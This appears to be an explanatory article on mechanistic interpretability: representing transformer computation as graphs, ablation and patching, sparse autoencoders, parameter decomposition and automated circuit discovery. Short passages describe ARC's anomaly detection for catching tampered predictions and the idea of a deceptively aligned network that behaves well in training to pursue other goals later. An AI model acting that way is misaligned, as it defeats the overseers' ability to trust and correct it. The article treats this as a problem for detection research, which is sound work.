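# Decomposing neural network computation into graphs for explanation and anomaly detection

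## A neural network as a graph of parts

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as a piece of text, applies a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps, and returns an output, such as a probability for every word that could come next. Decomposing the network means writing this computation as a graph, which is a set of parts with arrows showing where each part's result goes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how to reverse-engineer trained networks, use such graphs to explain particular behaviours. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works mostly on the theory of AI alignment, also wants to use them to estimate how often a network will do something without waiting to see it happen, and to detect when a network produces a familiar output in an unfamiliar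 way.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. After training, they stay the same for every input. Activations are the values the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they vary with the input. Most networks compute in layers. A typical layer multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result. The unit that produces one of these numbers is called a neuron. Anyone who has the model can print every weight and activation, but there are billions of them and they have no labels.

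### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. It then keeps one vector per token position, and each component changes that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers say a component "reads" from the stream when it applies a matrix of weights to the current sum, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its own result.

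The components are attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information between token positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give to the current token and each earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. A head can thus bring information about a name at the start of a sentence to the position where the model predicts the last word. An MLP block works on each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a non-linear function, and a second matrix multiplication. A layer usually holds many heads and one MLP block. Each head can count as a separate part with its own contribution to the sum, even though textbooks describe a layer's heads as a single operation that stacks their results and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. Elhage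 and colleagues pointed out that cutting this matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer.

Because each component adds its output to the stream, the stream's final state can be written as a single sum. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write it as the embedding plus the outputs of every head and MLP block in every layer. Like Elhage and colleagues, they leave out biases and the rescaling that real transformers apply before each component reads the stream. In an exact graph, the rescaling belongs inside the component that does the reading. A head in layer 2 can therefore affect an MLP block in layer 11 directly. Multiplying the earlier component's output weights by the later one's input weights shows how much of the earlier one's output the later one reads. The components also have to share the stream's limited number of dimensions, which is one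 source of superposition, where a vector represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

### Nodes, edges and circuits

A computational graph represents a network's computation as nodes that compute values and edges that carry those values between nodes, such that the graph gives the same output as the network. The edges run in one direction and never form a loop. Wherever a component f of a transformer acts on a sum a + b, Chen and colleagues draw one edge from a to f and another from b to f. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every head receives edges from all components in earlier layers, every MLP block receives edges from those components and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives an edge from every component.

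Even a small model has many edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) counts 32,491 in GPT-2. Most are between pairs of heads, because a head uses its input in three ways and each use counts as a separate edge. The number of nodes depends on what counts as a node. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines more recent models with roughly two to four billion weights. These models have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if each head and each MLP block is one node, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if each neuron inside the MLP blocks is a node instead.

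A circuit is a subgraph that someone claims is responsible for a given behaviour. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) formally defines it as a subset of the graph's edges, or equivalently a list of ones and zeros that marks each edge as in or out. Any subset fits this definition, so experiments are needed to test whether a proposed circuit is responsible for the behaviour.

### A toy network, and several graphs for it

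A network small enough to work through by hand makes the rest easier to follow. It has an input x, two first-layer components A1 and A2 that do not read each other, and one second-layer component B. A1 and A2 both read x. B reads the sum x + a1 + a2, where the small letters stand for the components' activations. The output is x + a1 + a2 + b. The graph has nine edges:

- from x to A1, to A2, to B and to the output;
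- from A1 to B and to the output;
- from A2 to B and to the output;
- from B to the output.

As a numerical example, suppose A1 doubles its input and A2 always returns 3. B subtracts 7 from what it receives and returns the result, or zero if the result is negative. The only inputs are 1 and 3, and they occur equally often. On input 3, A1 returns 6 and A2 returns 3, so B receives 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 and returns 5, and the output is 12 + 5 = 17. On input 1, B receives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and returns 0, so the output is 6.

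Other graphs compute the same thing. A1 and A2 could be a single node that returns 2x + 3, which leaves six edges. The graph could instead contain a node for the stream, which collects x + a1 + a2 after the first layer and passes the total to B and to the output. A third graph could separate the six routes from input to output, such as the one from x through A1 and B, and give each its own copy of x. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the transformer versions of these last two graphs and of the one with an edge between every pair of components, and note that the three are equivalent. The graph of separate routes is less practical because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers.

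The graphs are equivalent in that they produce the same output, but they differ in what an experimenter can change. In the nine-edge graph, an experimenter can change what B receives from A1 without changing what the output receives from A1. The graph with the stream as a node has no edge that allows this.

The researcher therefore chooses the decomposition, meaning the nodes and edges. Requiring correct outputs rules out few choices. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of networks, lets the researcher rewrite the original function as any graph that gives the same output on every input in the dataset. For the toy network, a table with the two entries "1 gives 6" and "3 gives 17" would meet this condition without explaining how the network computes those outputs.

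There may be no single correct graph for better methods to find, although much of the field talks as if there were. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that this assumption is unexamined. It draws a comparison with biology, where a scientist may study an organism, its organs, its cells or the molecules in them, and no one level is the real one. On this view, a decomposition is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This seems right as far as it goes, and some graphs still fail that test. The two-entry table, for example, gives no output for a third input and has no parts to intervene on.

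### Ablation

The basic experiment on a graph is ablation, which means replacing the value on a node or an edge with an uninformative one, recomputing everything downstream, and seeing how the output changes. Ablating a node changes the value that all its successors receive, whereas ablating an edge changes it for only one successor.

Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation replaces an activation with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on a different input. In the toy network, A1 gives 2 on input 1 and 6 on input 3, so its mean is 4. The intact network outputs 17 on input 3, and the ablations give the following results on that input.

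| Replacement | Output after ablating edge A1→B | Output after ablating node A1 | Output after ablating edge A2→B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Mean | 15 | 13 | 17 |
| Resample (value from input 1) | 13 | 9 | 17 |

As the last column shows, replacing A2's output with its mean or with its value on another input changes nothing, because A2 always returns 3. Zero ablation does change the output. Whether the edge from A2 to B belongs in the circuit therefore depends on the question. It belongs if we are asking whether B's result depends on A2 at all, but not if we are asking whether A2 carries anything to B that distinguishes one input from another. Miller and colleagues found this in a tiny transformer that computes what proportion of the preceding characters are the letter x. The model used one of its edges only for the position of each token, which is the same for every input.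 That edge is necessary under zero ablation but can be removed under resample ablation. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform.

Redwood Research argues for resampling. A researcher who says that a component does not matter usually means that its activation carries no information relevant to the behaviour, and rarely that it could be deleted. Resampling tests the first claim most directly, because the component keeps its normal range of values and loses only its connection to the current input. Zero and mean ablation can insert values that the rest of the network has never received. In the toy network, for example, mean ablation sets A1 to 4, although A1 only ever returns 2 or 6. Miller and colleagues are less critical of mean ablation. They say that both it and resampling keep the model closer to its usual activations than zero ablation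 does.

Resampling also has this problem, because it can combine values that each occur in normal running but never occur together. When B receives x = 3 from the current input and a1 = 2 from the other one, the sum is 8, but in normal running it is always 6 or 12.

### What a decomposition is for

Researchers most often use these graphs to explain a network's behaviour. They pick one behaviour, look for a small circuit that still produces it when everything else is ablated, and then try to work out what each node in the circuit computes.

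Estimation means calculating a number that describes the network's behaviour, such as its average loss (the score for how wrong its predictions are) or the probability of some rare output. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, which works badly for rare outputs. If an output occurs on one input in a billion, a million random runs have about a one in a thousand chance of producing it. ARC hopes to use the learned algorithm itself to infer how often unacceptable behaviour will occur, without needing an example of it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates properties of a network's behaviour directly from its weights.

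In the toy network, passing only averages along the edges gives the wrong average output. The true average is 11.5, halfway between 6 and 17. The averages are 2 for x, 4 for A1 and 3 for A2, which add up to 9. B turns 9 into 2, and the estimate comes out at 11. The error arises because B treats sums below 7 differently from sums above 7, so the average of its input does not determine the average of its output. A better estimate must account for how widely the sum varies, which depends on how x, a1 and a2 vary together.

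The third use is detecting anomalies. ARC's standard example, from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. In the training data, whenever the diamond appears to stay in the vault, it really does stay. In a new situation, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond in place. This prediction could be correct because the diamond will be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or swap in a fake between two frames of video, so that the pictures look the same.

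The predicted pictures are identical whether the diamond is safe or someone has tampered with the cameras, but the model computes them differently in the two cases. On the training data, the picture might stay steady because the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. After tampering, the cameras no longer pick up that light, and the explanation does not apply. ARC proposes finding the explanation that covers the normal cases and then checking whether it still accounts for the output on each new input. If it does not, the input is a mechanistic anomaly. Looking for unusual inputs does not settle whether the diamond is safe, because a strange situation can leave it safe, and the model may process an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

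If the toy network's components computed other functions, B might supply most of the output on every trusted input, while A2 supplied most of it on the new input, with the same total. A detector given only x and the output would miss this change. A detector given the edges might catch it, provided that the graph keeps A2 and B separate.

A network made of small, simple parts can still be unsafe. ARC considers a deceptively aligned network, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. No single neuron can be deceptive in this sense, so an analyst who checked the neurons one at a time would find nothing wrong. Any deception would come from how the parts interact, so ARC wants to decompose the network into parts that are simple and also "can't conspire against you".

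## Choosing what counts as a part

Drawing a graph of a network requires choosing a grain and a unit. The grain determines whether an experimenter can separate the routes that values take by component, by connection, or by complete path from input to output. The unit is what each node represents, such as an attention head, a neuron, a direction found by a second model, or a piece of the weights.

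### From nodes to paths

At the coarsest level, a component is either in the circuit or out of it. The toy network has three components, so it has eight possible circuits. None of them can show that A1 affects the output directly but not through B. Showing this requires the edge graph, which the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the residual-rewrite view.

The finest grain is the graph of separate paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, build this graph with a procedure they call Treeify. It finds any part whose output goes to more than one place, copies that part together with everything that feeds it, and gives each receiver a copy. It repeats this until no two receivers share anything. The result is a tree in which each copy of the input starts exactly one path. For the toy network, the tree computes

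x₁ + A1(x₂) + A2(x₃) + B(x₄ + A1(x₅) + A2(x₆))

When all six copies of the input have the same value, this equals the original network. To test whether B needs A1, an experimenter sets x₅ to 1 and leaves the other copies at 3. The output is then 13, the same as after resampling the edge from A1 to B.

In this network, each of the six paths has an edge that no other path uses, so the edges can isolate every path that the tree can. But if a third-layer component C also reads B, each edge on the path from x through A1, B and C also belongs to another path, so only the tree can isolate that path.

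The drawback is that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of components. In a network with one component per layer, an edge connects every pair of nodes (the input, the components and the output), and a path can visit or skip each component. So n components give (n + 2)(n + 1)/2 edges and 2ⁿ paths.

| Network | Components | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 3 | 9 | 6 |
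| 12 layers, one component each | 12 | 91 | 4,096 |
| 24 layers, one component each | 24 | 325 | 16,777,216 |

Real transformers have far more paths. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or none, and then go through the MLP block or skip it, which makes 26 options. Over twelve layers, that comes to about 95 million billion paths, even ignoring token positions.

Researchers therefore name a few paths that they think matter and treat the rest as a group. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction, in which a model that has already seen "Nathan" predicts "athan" after a later "N". In a two-layer transformer, two second-layer heads produced much of this behavior by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. The researchers tested hypotheses about these heads that a node graph could not express. The first was that the copied information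 came straight from the token's embedding, bypassing the first layer. It scored 64.1%, on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming the two heads do not matter and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. Adding eight paths through first-layer heads, each carrying information only from the token's own position, raised the score to 86.2%.

Edge graphs can also grow quickly as their parts become finer. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at each token position. On prompts where the model must work out which of two named people receives something, this gives GPT-2 small about 590,000 edges, up from about 32,000 when positions share nodes, and gives Llama-3-8B more than 25 million. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 10,296 edges and divides each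 edge into 64 directions, which makes 658,944 parts. Finer parts let a researcher discard more of what a behaviour does not use, but there are more of them to search.

### Superposition

Finer edges help less if the component at each end does several unrelated jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to unrelated kinds of input. Some representations also seem to be spread over several layers.

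The usual explanation is superposition, the packing of more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions. It works if each concept is usually absent. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. It can give the concepts the directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1 and a reading along either of the others gives −0.5. A non-linear function that turns negative numbers into zero removes this interference. If two concepts are present at strength 1, the reading for each is about 0.5 instead of 1, so the layer can represent a third concept but makes occasional errors. The first neuron responds to two of the concepts and the second to all three, so neither has a simple label.

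Researchers disagree about how badly this affects neurons in practice. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Using neurons avoids the need to train an auxiliary model and the errors such a model introduces. But sparsity describes how few units are active or needed, and a neuron that is rarely active can still have two meanings.

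### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concept directions from a network's activations. It is a small two-layer network that researchers usually train on activations from one place in the model. Given an activation vector h, its encoder computes a list of feature strengths f, which is usually much longer than h. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction ĥ:

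f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. In the standard version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. Each feature's direction must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could shrink all the strengths and lengthen the directions to compensate.

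The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. If one feature is present at a true strength of 1, the autoencoder does best by choosing f to minimise (1 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, it returns 0.9. Versions that drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features avoid this bias, but someone has to choose k.

Researchers can fit an autoencoder to an existing model, and many of the resulting features have recognisable meanings, but the reconstructions lose a lot of information. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Using more features reduces the error, but it may do so by replacing a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the limit, each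 data point would have its own feature.

The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder, even though the method was supposed to find the network's own units. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat conversations had them.

A more basic complaint is that activations are the inputs and results of a computation, while the weights and non-linear functions do the computing. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, partly address this. But an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online interpretability journal, points out that even perfect features would have to pass information through the low-dimensional residual stream. Multiplying out the weights between features would therefore show large connections between some that never interact on real data. These connections,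 called interference weights, make a graph look denser than the computation is.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the weights themselves. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and looks for a set of simpler vectors, called components, that sum to it. Each component should be simple, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. Needing only a few makes sense because a network does not use all its weights on every input. If part of a weight matrix responds only to activations in some direction, and the current activation has nothing in that direction, that part does not affect the output.

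The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which proposed defining a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour per data point. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input. It then runs the network with only the sum of the k most important components as its weights, and trains the components so that the output matches the original network's.

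Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, list its problems. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, the right k is rarely known in advance, and gradients can be a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing. Their replacement uses rank-one matrices, each of which measures its input along one direction and writes the result along another. It also trains a second model to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each rank-one piece on each input. The method then multiplies the piece by

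m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, and a piece with g = 0 keeps a random fraction of its strength. Training minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the mismatch between the summed pieces and the original weights;
- the change in the output when every layer has random multipliers;
- the change in the output when only one layer has them;
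- the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, for some p above zero, which pushes the importances towards zero.

The random multipliers help detect pieces that cancel each other. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly idle pieces at once would wrongly count these two as idle. Random multipliers usually remove more of one than the other, which changes the output. This version recovered the known mechanisms in a series of toy models, including two on which the older method did poorly.

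*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) took the next step by decomposing a small but real language model, with four layers and 67 million weights. It added an adversary that searches for the most damaging multipliers, and a penalty on pieces that matter too often. The method divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 pieces matter at any one token position. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the pieces switched on, and between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important ones, depending on the cutoff. The original model had already reached those higher losses after 8 to 12% of its training.

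The method has two advantages. First, it did not split features. When the number of available pieces ranged from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. Second, the method works on attention. In the second layer, one pair of pieces makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and ablating the query piece sharply reduced that attention. A graph with one node per head would spread this mechanism across several nodes.

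Bushnaq and colleagues also found that their method balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. After 20 steps of search, the output had diverged from the original by 0.83, on a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. After 320 steps, it had diverged by 40.2. Ablating certain combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output greatly. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the method should not have to be completely robust, since an adversary can exploit random noise in idle parts of the network, but they do not know how much robustness is enough. The method also does not explain how the pieces interact inside the non-linear functions. The researchers' graphs show how strongly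 one piece influenced another on a given input, but one cannot compute the output from such a graph alone, so it is not a computational graph in the sense used here.

### Training with sparse weights

Another option is to train a network whose graph is small from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trains transformers on Python code and, after every training step, sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron or residual-stream channel can then be a node and each remaining weight an edge, without an auxiliary model.

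They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two possible next tokens and removed nodes until only those needed for a given loss remained. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly non-zero weights) that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the correct single or double quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark opened the string, and another records which kind it was. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

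In a second circuit, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The intact model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones to reach similar ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. For a fixed total number of weights, more sparsity makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improves both, but hardware still handles sparse matrices inefficiently. According to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit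 sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the method's main attraction is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights, and a drawback is having to train a new model.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect on a second task. They call these results preliminary.

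Later work supports some of this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found smaller circuits in sparse models on two language tasks and a weaker, less consistent effect on a third. It also tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. Finding a small circuit that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the network performs it the same way.

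### Parts that are nearly independent

Sparsity is convenient to train for, but the uses of a graph suggest choosing parts that are close to independent. This makes it easier for an analyst to study one part without keeping track of all the others. It also suits ARC's estimation methods, which go further and treat quantities as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise.

The toy network shows how much this depends on how the network is divided into parts. Its true average output is 11.5. If an analyst knows how often x and a1 take each of their values but treats them as independent, B's input could be 6, 8, 10 or 12, although only 6 and 12 ever occur. B returns 0, 1, 3 and 5 on these inputs, which average 2.25, so the estimated output is 11.25. If the analyst instead uses one node to compute x + a1, which is always 3x, and keeps A2 separate, the new node returns 3 or 9 and A2 always returns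 3, so the two are independent. B then receives 6 or 12 and returns 0 or 5, and the estimate is exactly 11.5.

The same reasoning favours concept directions over neurons. In the example with two neurons and three concepts, a reading of 0.87 on the first neuron almost guarantees −0.5 on the second, even if the concepts occur independently. But an autoencoder's loss rewards having few active features, and these can still depend on each other. For example, when a broad feature splits into narrow ones that never appear together, the presence of one rules out the others. Sharkey and colleagues also note that the arrangement of feature directions seems to reflect the features' meaning and function, and a plain list of features omits that arrangement.

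Parameter decomposition comes closer to another kind of independence, which is independence under intervention. Removing one idle piece should make no difference, regardless of what happens to the other idle pieces. Pieces that meet this requirement may still be active at related times.

Parts have to be simple as well as independent, because merging the whole network into one node removes all dependence between parts but explains nothing. Learned parts also require extra information, because their features have to be specified before they can be used. One proposal for deciding when a new set of parts is worth using is ARC's measure of surprise, which adds the information needed to describe an explanation to the information needed to describe what it leaves unexplained.

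All these methods can be criticised for lacking a theoretical basis. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature. It is also unclear whether superposition accurately describes how networks represent things or is just a useful picture. Work based on formal theories of causality has not produced a standard set of parts, and nobody has turned theories of why networks generalise into a method for dividing networks into parts. Parameter decomposition has a similar problem, since Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

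Sharkey and colleagues reply that even confused concepts can be useful, and the bracket-counting prediction is a reasonable example. The missing theory matters more when a method fails, because without a definition of the right parts, a researcher cannot easily tell a bad decomposition from a network that has no simple parts. Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

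## Finding the edges that matter for a behaviour

After choosing a graph, a researcher looks for the small part of it that produces one behaviour. Much of this work uses the same task, in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", because John is the one giving. The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities, so the difference shows how strongly the model prefers the right name.

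### Patching with a pair of prompts

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Here the second prompt could be the same sentence with Mary doing the giving, so that the right answer becomes "John". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the first prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and let everything downstream recompute.
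3. Compare the logit difference with that of the intact run.

If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1, the model was relying on that head to tell the two prompts apart.

The two prompts should differ only in what the researcher wants to study. If both call for a name and both mention Mary and John, a head that only detects that a name comes next has the same activation in both, so patching it changes nothing. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the second prompt largely defines the task. If it contained a random name instead, the researcher would be looking for whatever makes the model prefer Mary to a random person.

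Patching also works in reverse, starting from the second prompt and restoring one component to its value on the first. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) treats the original direction as a test of whether a component is necessary and the reverse as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give different results. If two heads each supply the right name and one is enough, patching either one does little damage, but restoring either one recovers the answer.

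To trace a circuit, a researcher usually starts at the output, finds the heads that affect it directly, and then looks for the earlier heads that feed those. This requires patching edges instead of whole components. Path patching narrows the change further, to a single route. Suppose the toy network had a third-layer component C that also reads B. To test only the route from A1 through B to the output, the researcher must keep the change in B's result from reaching C. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' tree does this by giving each receiver its own copy of B. *IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) does it without copies, by calculating the change at each step and passing it only to the next component on the route. For example, if the network runs on input 3 and a1 is replaced with its value on input 1, a1 falls from 6 to 2, so B's result falls from 5 to 1. The researcher then subtracts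 4 from the output, while C still receives 5.

In work published in 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the two-names circuit in GPT-2 small by hand and found 26 attention heads in seven groups. According to Brunello and colleagues, Wang's team needed four runs of the model to measure a single edge.

### Greedy pruning

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and tries to remove edges one at a time, where removing an edge means giving its receiver the sender's value on the second prompt. It works backwards from the output, and at each node it tries the incoming edges in turn, beginning with those from the latest layers. Writing G for the full graph and H for what remains of it, ACDC removes an edge e permanently if

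D(G ‖ H without e) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the pruned model's, averaged over the prompts. It measures how far one distribution is from the other. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

ACDC leaves out the edges it has already removed when it tests the next one. If two edges do the same job, removing the first has no effect, but the second is then needed, so the order of testing determines which one stays in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found in one experiment that the order affected the result. Small losses can also add up, because each removal may worsen the metric by almost τ.

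ACDC evaluates the pruned model on the dataset once per edge, or about 32,000 times for GPT-2 small. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But on two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced the values on removed edges with values from a second prompt, though it recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. It also tended to miss attention heads that lower performance.

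### Replacing the experiment with a gradient

Attribution patching estimates all the patching results at once. Let m(a) be the logit difference as a function of one activation a, and let a′ be that activation on the second prompt. Patching changes the logit difference by m(a′) − m(a). If a′ is close to a, the slope of m at a gives a first-order approximation:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The estimated effect of ablating an edge from u to v is u's ablated output minus its original output, multiplied by the gradient of the behaviour metric with respect to v's input. Two forward passes give all the activations and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of edges.

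The approximation fails when the slope changes substantially between a and a′. In the toy network, B returns zero until its input reaches 7 and then rises one for one. If input 1 is the original and we patch the edge from A1 to B with the value from input 3, B's input rises from 6 to 10, so its result rises from 0 to 3. But the slope at 6 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of (6 − 2) · 0 = 0 and misses the edge. If input 3 is the original and we patch in the value from input 1, B's input falls from 12 to 8. The slope is 1 throughout that range, so the estimate of −4 is exact.

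Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope over the whole line from a to a′. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂m/∂a between a and a′)

As a1 goes from 2 to 6, B has slope 0 for the first quarter of the way and slope 1 for the rest. The average slope is 0.75, and multiplying it by the change in a1 gives 4 · 0.75 = 3, the true effect. In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points. With five points, at 2.8, 3.6, 4.4, 5.2 and 6, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 0.8, so the estimate is 4 · 0.8 = 3.2.

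Doing this for every activation requires a separate set of runs for each layer. A faster version moves only the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, and the network computes the activations at each point along the way. This needs only one set of runs, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be exact. In the toy network, moving x from 1 to 3 raises every term in B's input together, so B has slope 1 for five sixths of the way. The estimate is 4 with five points, the same number as before, and approaches 3.33 with many points, while the true effect is 3.

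Even exact effects for single edges do not add up. On input 3, patching the edge from x to B with the value from input 1 lowers the output by 2, and patching the edge from A1 to B lowers it by 4. Patching both lowers it by 5, because B's result cannot fall below zero. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, define the interaction between two edges as their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects, which is −5 − (−6) = 1 here. They prove that, for small changes in a smooth network, the interaction of two edges entering the same component is approximately

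Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the two edges' values and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the component's input. A separate score for each edge cannot express this term.

Interactions between components can reverse their ranking. In GPT-2's two-names circuit, the main heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and backup heads take over if the main heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main heads had an effect of 0.14, against 0.74 for the backups. When they held downstream components at their original values, so that those components could not compensate, the effect was 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

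### Learning which edges to keep

Mask learning takes interactions into account by adjusting all the edges together. Each edge gets a number α between 0 and 1, and its receiver gets the blend

α · (original value) + (1 − α) · (value on the second prompt)

The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the α's to minimise

D(full model ‖ masked model) + λ · (sum of all the α's)

The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions, and the second pushes every α towards zero. In the toy network, A2 returns 3 on both inputs, so the α's on its edges do not affect the first term, and the second term drives them to zero. After training, the researcher rounds each α to 0 or 1, or ranks the edges by their α values.

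One drawback is that researchers have to choose λ by trial and error, and each value gives a circuit of a different size. Another is that the network trains on blends of two activations, but the final circuit uses one or the other. Memory can also be a problem. Mueller and colleagues tested a version called uniform gradient sampling, and it did not fit on an 80-gigabyte processor for their larger models.

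Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, removed the penalty. At each training step, their method draws a random budget k and sets

α = σ(s + c)

where s is the edge's learned score, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is a constant chosen so that the α's sum to k. The same scores have to work for every budget, so one training run ranks all the edges and a researcher can cut a circuit of any size from the ranking. They also proved that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of the integrated-gradients scores. Mask learning can therefore start from roughly that estimate and go on to correct it.

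### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

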